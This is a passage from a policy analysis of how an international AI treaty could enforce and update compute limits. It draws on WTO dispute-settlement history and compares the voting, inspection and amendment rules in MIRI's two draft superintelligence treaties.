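The last column shows how long a safety margin lasts. If the drafters set the cap at a tenth of the level they think necessary, the margin lasts about two years at *g* = 3 but only nine months at *g* = 20.

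Nobody knows *g* precisely. A common starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

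Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6, but its results for different model families range from 1 to 50. For models released between 2023 and 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data, and its overall estimate is 20. Anson Ho, who had worked on the earlier estimates, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value was between 2 and 50.

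The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. In one comparison Ho describes, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies a yearly factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Parker Whitfill identifies another difficulty in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*. Current estimates are too low if the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, and too high if they run smaller ones.

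A cap might also lower *g* once it was in force. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together with other improvements from the literature, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the gains they could reconstruct at larger scale came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as runs get bigger. If past progress depended on ever larger runs, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency. But the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for large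 models is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's review also attributes much of recent progress to better data, and a compute cap would not stop developers from improving their data. One method, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. It makes existing capabilities much cheaper, but it does not by itself take the small model beyond what larger models can already do. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no new larger models to copy, so the table may overstate how far they could get this way.

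An average *g* also hides differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to more compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain in total to improvements that all developers share. But it finds that the compute developers need for the same capability can differ by a factor of up to 61, which is nearly four years of progress at *g* = 3. A cap that looks safe for the average developer could already be too high for the most efficient one.

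A low estimate of *g* weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Even at *g* = 2, the cap permits eight times as much effective computation after three years. Efficiency gains also let developers train forbidden models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the computation a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with *g* = 3, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability 59-fold in three years.

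This is also a problem for the idea that unanimity protects everyone. If Varda blocks a lower threshold, the other 39 members are left with a limit that permits more each year, although none of them agreed to the added risk. Buchanan and Tullock accept in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a failure to act together can leave people exposed to harm. The political scientist Rae (1975) went further and argued that deciding by universal consent is logically impossible, because people cannot escape being vulnerable to one another's authority.

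### Could limits on research slow the erosion?

Defenders of a fixed cap can reply that *g* depends partly on policy. Barnett's plan would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to spread training across many small sites. If such restrictions reduced *g* from 6 to 1.5, three years of negotiation would weaken the cap about threefold instead of 216-fold. He thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

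Inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips. Barnett suggests tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, and other states might notice if a government hired many of them for a secret project. But researchers could move to a country outside the treaty, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would presumably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching people will achieve much less, and *g* could rise.

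Restricting research also brings back the problem of slow rule-making. Someone has to define which research is forbidden, and the definition will become outdated as the field changes. A separate, easier procedure for updating technical limits would address the erosion more directly, but members would have to give up some control over the limits.

Some writers would accept slow enforcement as well as slow rule-making for now. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, advised the UN to build norms and consensus before moving to enforceable rules, which would give regulators time to gain technical expertise. The UN's Panel and Dialogue broadly follow this advice. The advice makes sense if states would refuse anything stronger, but developers also make progress in that time. At *g* = 10, the compute needed for a given model would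 have fallen a thousandfold in the three years since the paper appeared.

The table sets out how each combination of speeds can fail.

| | Slow rule-making | Fast rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast enforcement** | The body stops illegal runs in time, but its limit permits more dangerous models each year. Pressure grows on the tribunal to stretch the old text. | A majority can impose a new limit and punish a state soon afterwards for exceeding it. The states with leading developers may refuse to join or may leave. |
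| **Slow enforcement** | Forbidden runs finish before anyone rules on them, and the limit goes out of date as well. Members have little reason to trust that others are complying. | The limit is up to date, but a developer can break it and keep the model. Members that comply fall behind those that do not. |

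## What happened when the World Trade Organization paired binding rulings with consensus?

From 1995 to 2019, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not block a ruling against it, but it could block almost any new rule. The WTO's experience in those years is the fullest test so far of binding enforcement paired with rule-making by consensus. Members have used the dispute procedure heavily, and Brazil's 2026 complaint against the United States is number 646. The arrangement broke down when the United States, which believed that the WTO's appeal judges were making rules, blocked the appointment of new judges.

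### From complaint to retaliation

In July 2026, the US imposed extra duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on many Brazilian goods. A member with a complaint must first hold consultations, and the two governments met on 25 September without settling, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil then asked for a panel, usually three trade specialists who hear the case and write a report. On 24 November, the US blocked the request in the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat. An accused member can do this only once, so the case will go ahead automatically if Brazil asks again on 17 December, as Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains.

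The table gives the procedure as the negotiators designed it.

| Stage | Time limit or guideline | Can the accused member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | No, but it can settle |
| Request for a panel | Two meetings | Only at the first meeting |
| Panel | 6 to 9 months | No |
| Appeal on points of law | 60 to 90 days | No |
| Adoption of the report | 30 days after an appeal | Only if every member, including the winner, agrees to reject the report |
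| Compliance | About 15 months | No, but it chooses how to comply |
| Retaliation | Within 60 days, if arbitrators must fix the amount | No, but it can contest the amount |

Even a final ruling does not force a government to change its law. According to *WTO 2025 Restoring Binding Dispute Settlement* (Wolff, 2022), the loser can keep the offending measure and compensate the winner with other trade concessions, or it can accept that the winner will automatically receive permission to retaliate. Suppose Brazil wins and arbitrators find that the American duties cost it $2 billion of exports a year. Brazil could then raise its own duties on American goods until they kept out about $2 billion of trade.

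The stages up to the end of the compliance period add up to about two and a half years, and appeals often overran. The WTO's enforcement was binding and hard to obstruct, but slower than an AI body would need.

### The veto before 1995

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1947 to 1994, a panel's report could be adopted only by consensus, so the losing party could block it. In 1988 the European Economic Community complained that this made a party "both judge and jury in its own case". But Lamp (2025) points out in *Arrested norm development* that the Community found the alternative "equally illogical", because a country that could not block a report might be bound by an interpretation it had never agreed to.

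The veto also affected what panels wrote. According to Gu, panels stayed close to the text because they needed the loser's consent.

Governments gave up the veto for different reasons. Wolff recalls that US trading partners resented its threats of unilateral trade measures, while the US wanted to curb the distortions caused by Europe's farm policy. The new procedure also came in a package with agreements on services and intellectual property that the US very much wanted.

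The negotiators tried to address the Community's worry by giving governments two separate roles. Members would have almost no way to stop a ruling in the Dispute Settlement Body, but in the WTO's political organs, the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, they would have "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations of the agreements, which would let them correct judges who misread a rule.

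### Rule-making among 166 members

Three quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of 166, can adopt an authoritative interpretation of its agreements, but they have never done so. In practice they take all decisions by consensus, and Lamp finds that they have never settled a contested question by vote.

Some negotiators intended this result. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, told Lamp that the US wanted to prevent developing countries from using interpretations to undo the new agreements, and that the provisions were drafted to be unusable. The drafting record supports his account. A draft of December 1991 simply gave the political organs the power to interpret the agreements, normally by majority vote. The final text added the three-quarters threshold, a preference for consensus, a recommendation from a specialised council, and a ban on interpretations that amount to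 amendments.

Members found it nearly as hard to make new rules. In three decades, they have concluded two major agreements that cover the whole membership, one on customs procedures and one on fisheries subsidies. The Doha round, a broad negotiation launched in 2001, broke down in July 2008 over agriculture, and farm talks have been deadlocked since.

Smaller groups of members have tried to go ahead without the rest. An agreement to make foreign investment easier has 131 participants, or 79 per cent of WTO members, but bringing it into the WTO's legal framework requires consensus. Opponents have blocked it twelve times, and India did so alone at least once, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

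Members can also lose an existing rule if they need consensus to renew it. Since 1998 they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but they had to keep renewing the agreement. In March 2026, ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to agree on a renewal, and it lapsed. By May, 60 members had accepted a permanent ban on these duties among themselves, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports. An AI treaty with temporary limits could lose them in the same way if renewal required everyone's consent.

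Meanwhile, members kept bringing disputes, and a panel cannot send a case back on the grounds that the text is unclear. Under the dispute rules, adjudicators must "clarify" the agreements using the ordinary methods of treaty interpretation. Some negotiators had noticed before 1995 that choosing between two possible readings means making law. Because the political organs stayed silent, panels and the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, made nearly all of those choices.

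### Zeroing

The most damaging example concerned the arithmetic behind anti-dumping duties. An exporter "dumps" a product by selling it abroad for less than its normal value, usually the price at home. The importing country may then charge a duty of up to the difference if the imports injure its own industry.

Suppose a company sells steel pipe at home for $100 and ships four equal batches to the United States at $90, $95, $105 and $110. The average American price is also $100, so there is no dumping overall. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first two batches as dumped by $10 and $5, but counts the two expensive batches as zero instead of minus $5 and minus $10. It finds $15 of dumping on $400 of sales and can charge a duty of 3.75 per cent.

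The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. In an investigation, the authority normally compares the average home price with the average price of "all comparable export transactions", or compares individual sales with each other. When export prices differ markedly between buyers, regions or periods, it may instead compare the average home price with the prices of individual exports. If a provision of the agreement has more than one permissible reading, an unusual deference rule requires a panel to accept a national authority's measure that rests on one of them.

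India challenged zeroing in a case about European duties on bed linen, and won on appeal in March 2001. The Appellate Body reasoned that an authority treating a $110 sale as a $100 sale has not taken full account of the prices of "all" comparable transactions. Later rulings against the US also rejected zeroing in the annual reviews where American officials set the final duty, in the comparison of individual sales and, in 2016, in the exceptional third method. The words "all comparable export transactions" apply to only one of these calculations, so the judges relied on a broader argument that dumping is a property of the product as a whole, not of single shipments. In 2008 they also reversed a panel that had declined to follow them, which made their earlier rulings look much like binding precedent.

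The US saw this as law-making. The US, the European Communities and Canada had all practised zeroing and believed that the agreement allowed it. The US argued that it had made concessions in the negotiations to secure this right, and that the rule on deference should have protected its reading even if others were possible. The Appellate Body answered that the ordinary methods of interpretation left no permissible reading that allowed zeroing. Its 2001 ruling was firmly based on the word "all". The American complaint is stronger against the later rulings, which depended more on inference.

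The members could have settled the question themselves, and Lamp reconstructs why they did not. The European Communities disagreed with the bed linen ruling but promised to comply, and said it would also review its other duties, which the ruling did not require. Canada's steel industry wanted protection from imports, while its lumber industry wanted access to the American market, and the lumber industry prevailed. That left the US nearly alone, and it refused to "pay twice" for a right it thought it already had.

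The countries that benefited had no reason to bargain either. A Canadian negotiator told Lamp that a ban on zeroing was "something we already had in our pocket". In 2007–08, the US proposed an amendment to allow zeroing in all circumstances. The chair of the talks suggested allowing it in some, but a large group of members objected. The whole Doha round then collapsed.

The same thing could happen in the Varda example. If a tribunal ruled that "training" includes post-training, Merrow would gain a tighter limit without giving anything up, and Varda would have to offer concessions to restore the meaning it thought it had ratified.

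### Committees that stopped writing things down

Members could also have guided the judges before a dispute arose. The WTO's many technical committees kept producing useful documents while the larger negotiations stalled. Then, in a dispute between Mexico and the US over tuna labels, the Appellate Body treated a committee decision on technical standards as an agreement among the members about what the treaty meant.

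The US said it was "disturbed" and predicted that committees would find it harder to approve anything. Lamp's evidence supports this prediction. In 2018 the committee on food safety and animal and plant health had a finished catalogue of available tools that everyone considered useful, but could not adopt it because members disagreed over a disclaimer about its legal status. A working group on anti-dumping practice stopped issuing recommendations and last met in October 2015. Officials who tried to revive the discussion elsewhere could continue only on the understanding that there would be no minutes or written product.

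An AI body would depend heavily on technical working groups to work out how to count FLOP or test a model. If engineers suspect that a tribunal will treat their working paper as law, their governments will send lawyers to edit it. The treaty could prevent this by stating which technical documents have legal force.

### The Appellate Body runs out of judges

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints members by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment even though it cannot block a ruling. The US first declined to renominate its own appointees, then opposed the reappointment of a Korean member, and from 2017 blocked all appointments. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals.

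This disabled much more than the appeal stage, because the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A member that loses before a panel can block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Wolff lists the European Union, the US, Russia, China, India, Brazil and Korea among those that have "appealed into the void", and compares the result to the old GATT veto. Members had filed 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian.

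WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala says the system still works. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), she agrees that appeals into the void are a valid concern but says members still use committees, talks and panels. A WTO release on EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, reports that in two years members brought 22 new cases, adopted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other disputes.

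Those figures show that many governments still want a ruling or a settlement. But members now bring fewer cases. They brought roughly 590 in the first 25 years, or about 24 a year, while the Jakarta Post reports 55 since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The paralysis may not explain all of the decline, since members may have already settled many old questions.

### A substitute court for those who want one

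In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an existing article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets two members agree to arbitration. Participants promise in advance that three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten will decide any appeal between them, and that neither side will block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

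The MPIA has 61 members and has resolved two appeals. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the participants' commitment to a timely and binding end to their disputes matters more than the number of appeals. The US has not joined. According to Wolff, its officials saw the MPIA as a copy of the court they had rejected, especially because its arbitrators discuss questions of interpretation among themselves to keep their rulings consistent.

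The MPIA is an encouraging precedent for AI in one respect, because it shows that a coalition can restore binding rulings among its members without anyone else's permission. But a coalition like this cannot bind a country that has left, and in frontier AI that country might have most of the leading developers.

### Reform talks to November 2026

In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drew up principles that met several American complaints. Appeals would normally end within 90 days, judges would not review the meaning of national laws, and earlier rulings would not be binding precedent. The US replied that the principles fell far short. It wanted other members to first accept that the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate.

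In June 2022, ministers promised a working dispute system by 2024. The Guatemalan diplomat Marco Molina led informal talks that produced a text of more than fifty pages, which left open whether there should be an appeal. He reportedly lost his post days after the text's publication in February 2024, and members missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute reform after December 2024.

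Neither the Yaoundé conference in March 2026 nor a two-day General Council meeting in October produced agreement on reform, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). In September, members had agreed that they needed to relearn how the dispute system had developed. In separate talks on decision-making and other reforms, members aim for some outcome in 2028, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

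On 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd time the group had tried. The US refused again and referred back to the 56 examples it had given in October of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations between 2000 and 2019.

### Who or what was to blame?

In a 174-page report of February 2020, the United States accused the Appellate Body of judicial overreach. It said the body had re-examined facts when it should have kept to law, and had filled gaps that members had left. Wolff says that officials in successive administrations and members of both parties in Congress agreed that the judges had strayed from their task. Most other WTO members thought that the Appellate Body had largely done its job, and that respecting the law means accepting defeats. Europeans saw different weaknesses, such as too few resources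 and slow compliance by losing parties.

Lamp puts more of the blame on the members' "underreach". Even a badly mistaken ruling would have mattered less if they had corrected it, and he thinks a clarification after the first zeroing case could have prevented decades of litigation. Gu also focuses on the institutions. The smaller group of members he proposes would interpret the agreements, and the judges would only apply them. However, the US shares the blame for the members' failure to correct the judges, since it had helped to make correction almost impossible.

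American domestic politics affected when and how the United States acted. Its complaints began in the early 2000s, but it did not block all appointments until the first Trump administration, which distrusted international commitments more generally. The Biden administration kept the block and repeated the complaint that members were winning new rules through litigation.

US objections now go well beyond the appeal judges. *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (RTTNews, 2026) describes an article in which Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the WTO had been no help against Chinese competition or large trade imbalances. Better judges would not change either problem. The US duties that Brazil is challenging are also the kind of unilateral measure that binding dispute settlement was meant to replace.

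Because the WTO appointed judges by consensus, one discontented government could disable the whole system by vetoing appointments. The veto let the US remain a member and bring its own complaints while depriving everyone else of a final judgment. Without it, the US could still have ignored rulings or left the WTO, but it would have had to do so openly and accept the consequences.

### Appointing judges by majority

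Several trade lawyers have proposed getting around the veto with a majority vote, which the WTO's founding agreement allows the General Council to use when consensus fails. In 2017 the law professor Pieter Jan Kuijper suggested filling the vacancies this way, and Henry Gao made a similar case in 2021. Members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and on this view one member should not be able to use a voting procedure to stop the others from doing so. The 132 members behind Colombia's proposal would easily form a majority. A version of the majority-vote plan published in 2025 would appoint fewer than seven judges, so that appeals could restart while members kept some leverage for reform.

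The legal difficulty is that the dispute rules expressly require consensus in the Dispute Settlement Body. Peter Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body member, argues that the General Council becomes that body whenever it discusses disputes, and so must follow the same rule. He accepts that the Ministerial Conference could lawfully act but thinks it is unlikely to do so.

Geraldo Vidigal objects on principle to appointing judges over a member's veto. He compares the veto to a fire alarm that lets members signal they have lost confidence in the court, and argues that overriding it would undermine the rule of law. Many governments also fear that a vote on judges would lead to votes on everything else. The US, the largest contributor to the WTO's budget, would probably reject any judgment from judges it had voted against.

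That last objection is the most serious, but judges appointed by majority could still give final rulings in disputes among the other members. It is harder to say how many members want that. Although 132 ask for the Appellate Body's return, only 61 have joined the MPIA, which already offers them an appeal. Some governments may be willing to give up their way of avoiding binding rulings only if the US does the same.

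### Designs between the two vetoes

Under GATT, the losing party could block a ruling, whereas under the WTO, the winning party can block a ruling's rejection. Lamp looks for designs between these two that would let judges decide cases while members control what the rules mean.

In the 1980s, governments considered "consensus minus two", under which everyone except the two disputing parties would have had to accept a report. In the Varda example, Varda could not have blocked the finding against it, but an ally could have done so on its behalf, which worried negotiators. From 2002, the US and Chile proposed letting the disputing parties delete passages from a ruling by agreement. Other members feared that a powerful loser would press a weaker winner to remove reasoning the loser disliked.

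Lamp himself suggests letting judges or either party refer a disputed term to the members while the case continues, though he calls this unrealistic. Varda's assembly would receive two or more readings of "training" and vote by a deadline. The reading with the most votes would decide Varda's case, but it would become the general rule only if 30 of the 40 members supported it. This would avoid stalling the case and give members final authority over the law. The weakness is that governments would vote knowing which party each reading favored.

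Molina's text has a milder version, in which an advisory group could recommend that members treat an interpretation as unpersuasive without agreeing on a better one, or could just record how many members held each view. Its recommendations would still need consensus.

### Lessons for an AI body

Any treaty with a standing tribunal would face this problem with appointments. Drafters who remove the veto over rulings should also check who can block a judge's appointment, a budget or a quorum. The treaty could let sitting judges stay until their successors arrive, or let an outside official fill a seat after a deadline. It could also make a panel's decision final whenever the appeal court cannot sit, which is close to an idea that WTO members discussed on 27 October 2026.

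Gap-filling by a tribunal would probably be worse for AI than for trade. Zeroing was an old and well-understood method when the dispute began, whereas an AI tribunal would have to apply its text to techniques developed after the text was written. Members therefore need a way to correct the tribunal that they will use in practice. The WTO's rules allowed correction by a three-quarters vote, but members did not use it.

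The WTO's system of remedies would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. WTO arbitrators can estimate how much trade a duty has blocked and authorise the winning country to block the same amount. There is no comparable way to measure the harm from a forbidden training run, and letting the winning country train a forbidden model of its own would defeat the treaty. Some proposed AI bodies would restrict trade instead, but someone would still have to decide what value of lost chip sales corresponds to a given risk.

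Trade violations are also easier to reverse than a completed training run. A government can remove an illegal duty after two and a half years of proceedings, and exports can recover.

Governments also had a reason to accept losing trade disputes, because most large economies brought some cases and defended others. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, and the EU has filed 114. The US and China would be the main targets of any limit on frontier training, so they would have fewer wins to offset their losses.

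## How would draft treaties against superintelligence decide violations and change rules?

MIRI, a non-profit research institute, published two draft treaties in late 2025 that would halt work towards superintelligence. Both define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In each draft, a council of states, rather than a tribunal like the WTO's, would decide whether a member had broken the rules. The council would also choose the response and control changes to the technical limits. Many of the articles are nearly identical, but the two councils have different members and voting rules.

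### Fifteen members or two

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025) would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. The Conference, in which every party has one vote, meets at least once a year, sets policy and adopts the budget. The fifteen-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members the Conference elects for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat, led by a director-general, does the daily work.

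The council resembles the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto. Each member has one vote, ten members make a quorum, and a majority decides almost everything. Two thirds must agree to appoint or recall the director-general, or to exempt an activity from the training limits.

MIRI's draft treaty does not define "majority" consistently. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, or eight votes. A new technical limit needs only a majority of those present and voting, so six votes would be enough if ten members attended and all voted. A finding of violation needs "a majority", but the draft does not say whether that means a majority of the council or of those voting. MIRI warns that its staff are not well versed in international law and offers the draft as an illustration, but negotiators would have to settle which majority applies before anyone signed.

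In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a second draft, which has no Conference. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and all "proactive" decisions require consensus. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules, but either council member can veto its decisions. Other states can join the agreement, and the council may invite them to its discussions, but they have no vote unless the council admits them as members.

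The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is reactive and needs less agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide from May 2026, describes the council's governance functions as unanimous and adds that its members may "perhaps ultimately" remain the United States and China. The version Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 kept the two-member council.

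### What counts as a violation

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The lower limit mainly targets models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. States cannot stop people from running the open models, but they might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

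Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to Scher and colleagues, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

These definitions would defeat Varda's argument that "training" means only pre-training. In both drafts, a training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Varda's pre-training (8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and post-training (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would each break a limit. However, the definitions leave open whether several post-training runs on the same model count together. A developer could carry out twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each and argue that every one was legal, although the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

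The developer would still have to report each run in advance, as both drafts require for runs above 10²² FLOP. Under the September draft, a run is approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, though the agency can keep extending the deadline. Under the November draft, a run cannot go ahead unless American and Chinese inspectors are both at the site and both approve it in writing. The developer may also use only techniques on an approved list.

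### From an inquiry to a penalty

A member that suspects another of a violation can notify it and inform the council and the director-general. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask the council to judge the matter. It can also request a challenge inspection, and the text does not require it to wait for the explanation first.

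Once the council approves an inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. A reluctant host could use this to stall, so the drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors. A country can receive at most twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council changes this limit.

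If the council finds a violation, Article XI gives it four possible responses, and their wording differs in legal force. The council can "require" more monitoring or restrictions, which could include a halt to training, and can "require" the state to give up AI hardware. But it can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" protective actions, the drafts' term for measures that may include force.

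The two requirements appear to be binding. Article I of the September draft, for instance, requires each party to carry out the treaty's obligations and measures. Each government can decide whether to follow a call for sanctions, because the drafts have no equivalent of Article 25 of the UN Charter, which requires members to carry out Security Council decisions.

The articles on chips may provide a firmer sanction. Under both drafts, no party may sell AI chips without authorisation from the agency or technical body. Sales between members are presumed approved, but a finding of illegal training would be a good reason to refuse. If the agency refused, every member would have to stop selling chips to Varda, whether or not it supported sanctions.

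Neither draft provides for appeals or bars an accused state from voting on its own case. Neither separates judging from rule-making, which the WTO tried to do. A council that disliked the result of applying an old definition could change the definition, so it would have less need than the WTO's Appellate Body had to stretch the meaning of the text. But an accused state could argue its case only to government representatives.

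### Permission to use force

Article XII, also nearly identical in the two drafts, lets a member take protective actions when there is credible evidence that another member, an outside state or a private group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions may include cyber operations and limited military force. They must be necessary and proportionate, and milder measures such as sanctions must come first except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

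The state does not need the council's permission to act. A council recommendation would add political support, but no legal authority beyond what the article already gives the state. The council reviews the action afterwards and, if it finds the action unjustified, can impose the same measures as for any other violation.

Other parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression and not to retaliate. That promise cannot bind states outside the treaty. It might not make the action lawful even among members, because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The drafts justify force as self-defence, on the grounds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it allows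 a state to strike first.

### Changing the limits and the treaty

In the September draft, the secretariat proposes a new limit and the council tries to reach consensus on it. If there is no consensus after 24 hours, the council votes. This deadline may not apply to inspections or findings, because it appears in the clause on technical changes. However, the clause begins by referring to all "matters of substance".

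Where the treaty sets its compute thresholds could also affect who can change them. MIRI put its figures in the main text to make them concrete but expects a real treaty to leave many such details to other documents. If negotiators moved the thresholds to an annex, the Conference would revise them on the council's recommendation, under a separate clause. All the parties would then vote on a change that fifteen states could otherwise make in a day.

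In the November draft, the technical body can change most definitions and methods unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Both drafts also let the director-general make an emergency update when inaction would pose a security risk. The update can alter a training limit, the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. It takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer.

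The agency or technical body can test models that developers train within the limits, to see whether the limits need revision. Every three years, a conference reviews how the treaty is working, but neither draft gives it the power to change anything.

The drafts differ most on amendments to the main text. In the September draft, one third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but one rejection still blocks it for everyone. The voting rules can change only in this way. In the November draft, amendments take effect as soon as the United States and China agree. Other members can send suggestions, which the council may ignore.

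A member can leave either treaty with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still face protective actions afterwards. A government that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

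Under the November draft, if one founding member left before the council had admitted anyone else, the other could reach "consensus" alone and rewrite the agreement for every remaining party.

| Step | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an inquiry | Within five days | Within five days | Yes |
| Challenge inspection | Eight of fifteen council members | US and China together | Yes; access within 24 hours |
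| Finding of violation | Council majority | US and China together | It permits the measures below |
| More monitoring, a halt, loss of chips | Council majority | US and China together | Yes |
| Sanctions | Council majority can call for them | US and China together can call for them | No |
| Protective actions | Any party may act; a council majority may recommend it | Any party may act; US and China together may recommend it | No duty to act; parties may not retaliate if the action qualifies |
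| Review of protective actions | Council majority | US and China together | It can lead to binding measures |
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency; silence for 30 days is approval unless it extends the deadline | Both American and Chinese inspectors | Yes |
| Exemption from the training limits | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either vetoes | Yes |
| New threshold | Consensus for 24 hours, then a majority of those voting | Technical body, unless either vetoes | Yes |
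| Emergency update | Director-general for 30 days, then a majority of those voting | Director-general for 30 days, then both US and China | Yes, immediately |
| Amendment | Every party | US and China together | Yes, on all parties |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice | Twelve months' notice | Duty to give up large clusters first |

### An illegal run in Varda

Suppose Varda, an ordinary member without a permanent seat, is hiding the data centre described earlier. Its chips are about as powerful as 2,000 H100s at full speed. They would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days, compared with 58 days for the invented treaty's limit of 10²⁵. If Merrow waited five days for Varda's explanation, the council voted the same day and Varda used its full 24 hours, inspectors would arrive on day six, so Merrow would do better to request an inspection at once.

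An undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s is more than a hundred times the permitted size, so it breaks the treaty whatever Varda was using it for. The inspectors would not have to reconstruct the whole run to establish a violation.

Under the September draft, Merrow needs eight council votes for the inspection and a majority to find a violation. Varda might hold an elected seat, but its vote alone would not be enough to protect it. After finding a violation, the council could order a halt, take away the chips and call for sanctions. Varda's allies could block these steps only if there were enough of them to deny a majority.

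Under the November draft, Merrow can ask for help but has no vote. The United States and China must both agree to the inspection, then to any finding of a violation, then to each penalty. If they agree, they could settle the case faster than a fifteen-member council. If Varda is an ally of either country, that country can end the case at any stage.

The difference is large when opinion is divided. If each member independently had a 60 per cent chance of supporting an inspection, at least eight of fifteen members would support it 79 per cent of the time, but two members would both support it only 36 per cent of the time. Real governments would follow their allies, which might make the larger council less predictable, but one friendly government would still find it harder to protect Varda there.

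### A suspected run in the United States or China

Under the September draft, if China had credible evidence of a hidden training run at an American military site, it and seven other members could order an inspection even if the United States objected. The same procedure would apply to a suspected Chinese site. A majority could also find that the United States had broken the treaty and order it to give up hardware.

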